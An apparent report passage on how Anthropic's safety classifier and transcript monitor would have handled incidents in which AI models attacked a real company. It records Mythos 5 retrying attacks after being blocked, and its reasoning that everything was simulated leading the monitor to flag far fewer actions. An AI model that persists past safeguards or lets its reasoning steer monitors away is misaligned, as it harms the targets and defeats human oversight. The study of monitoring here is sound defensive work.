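Anthropic applied this classifier to the records of three of the incidents. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the internal research model's. The records also contain permitted and harmless actions, so these figures don't give the classifier's error rate, but 7% is a clear failure. Anthropic attributes it to the run looking unusually like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier was instructed to allow.

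The difference in block rates matters for the rule about three blocks in a row. If blocks fell at random, three in a row would come after an average of about 7 actions at a block rate of 66%, 11 actions at 55%, and about 3,100 actions at 7%. Real blocks probably come in clusters, which would lower the 3,100 figure.

In a small number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a block, whereas Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Anthropic thinks the classifier would have stopped both. Three transcripts of hacking exercises are not enough to estimate how the classifier performs on office work, where a harmful action may look routine.

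An agent's mistake can spread to a separate monitor that reviews its transcripts afterwards. When the transcripts included Mythos 5's reasoning, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. The reasoning helped in the research model's case, because the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it had caused. A company could therefore run the monitor both with and without the agent's reasoning, and investigate any action flagged either time.
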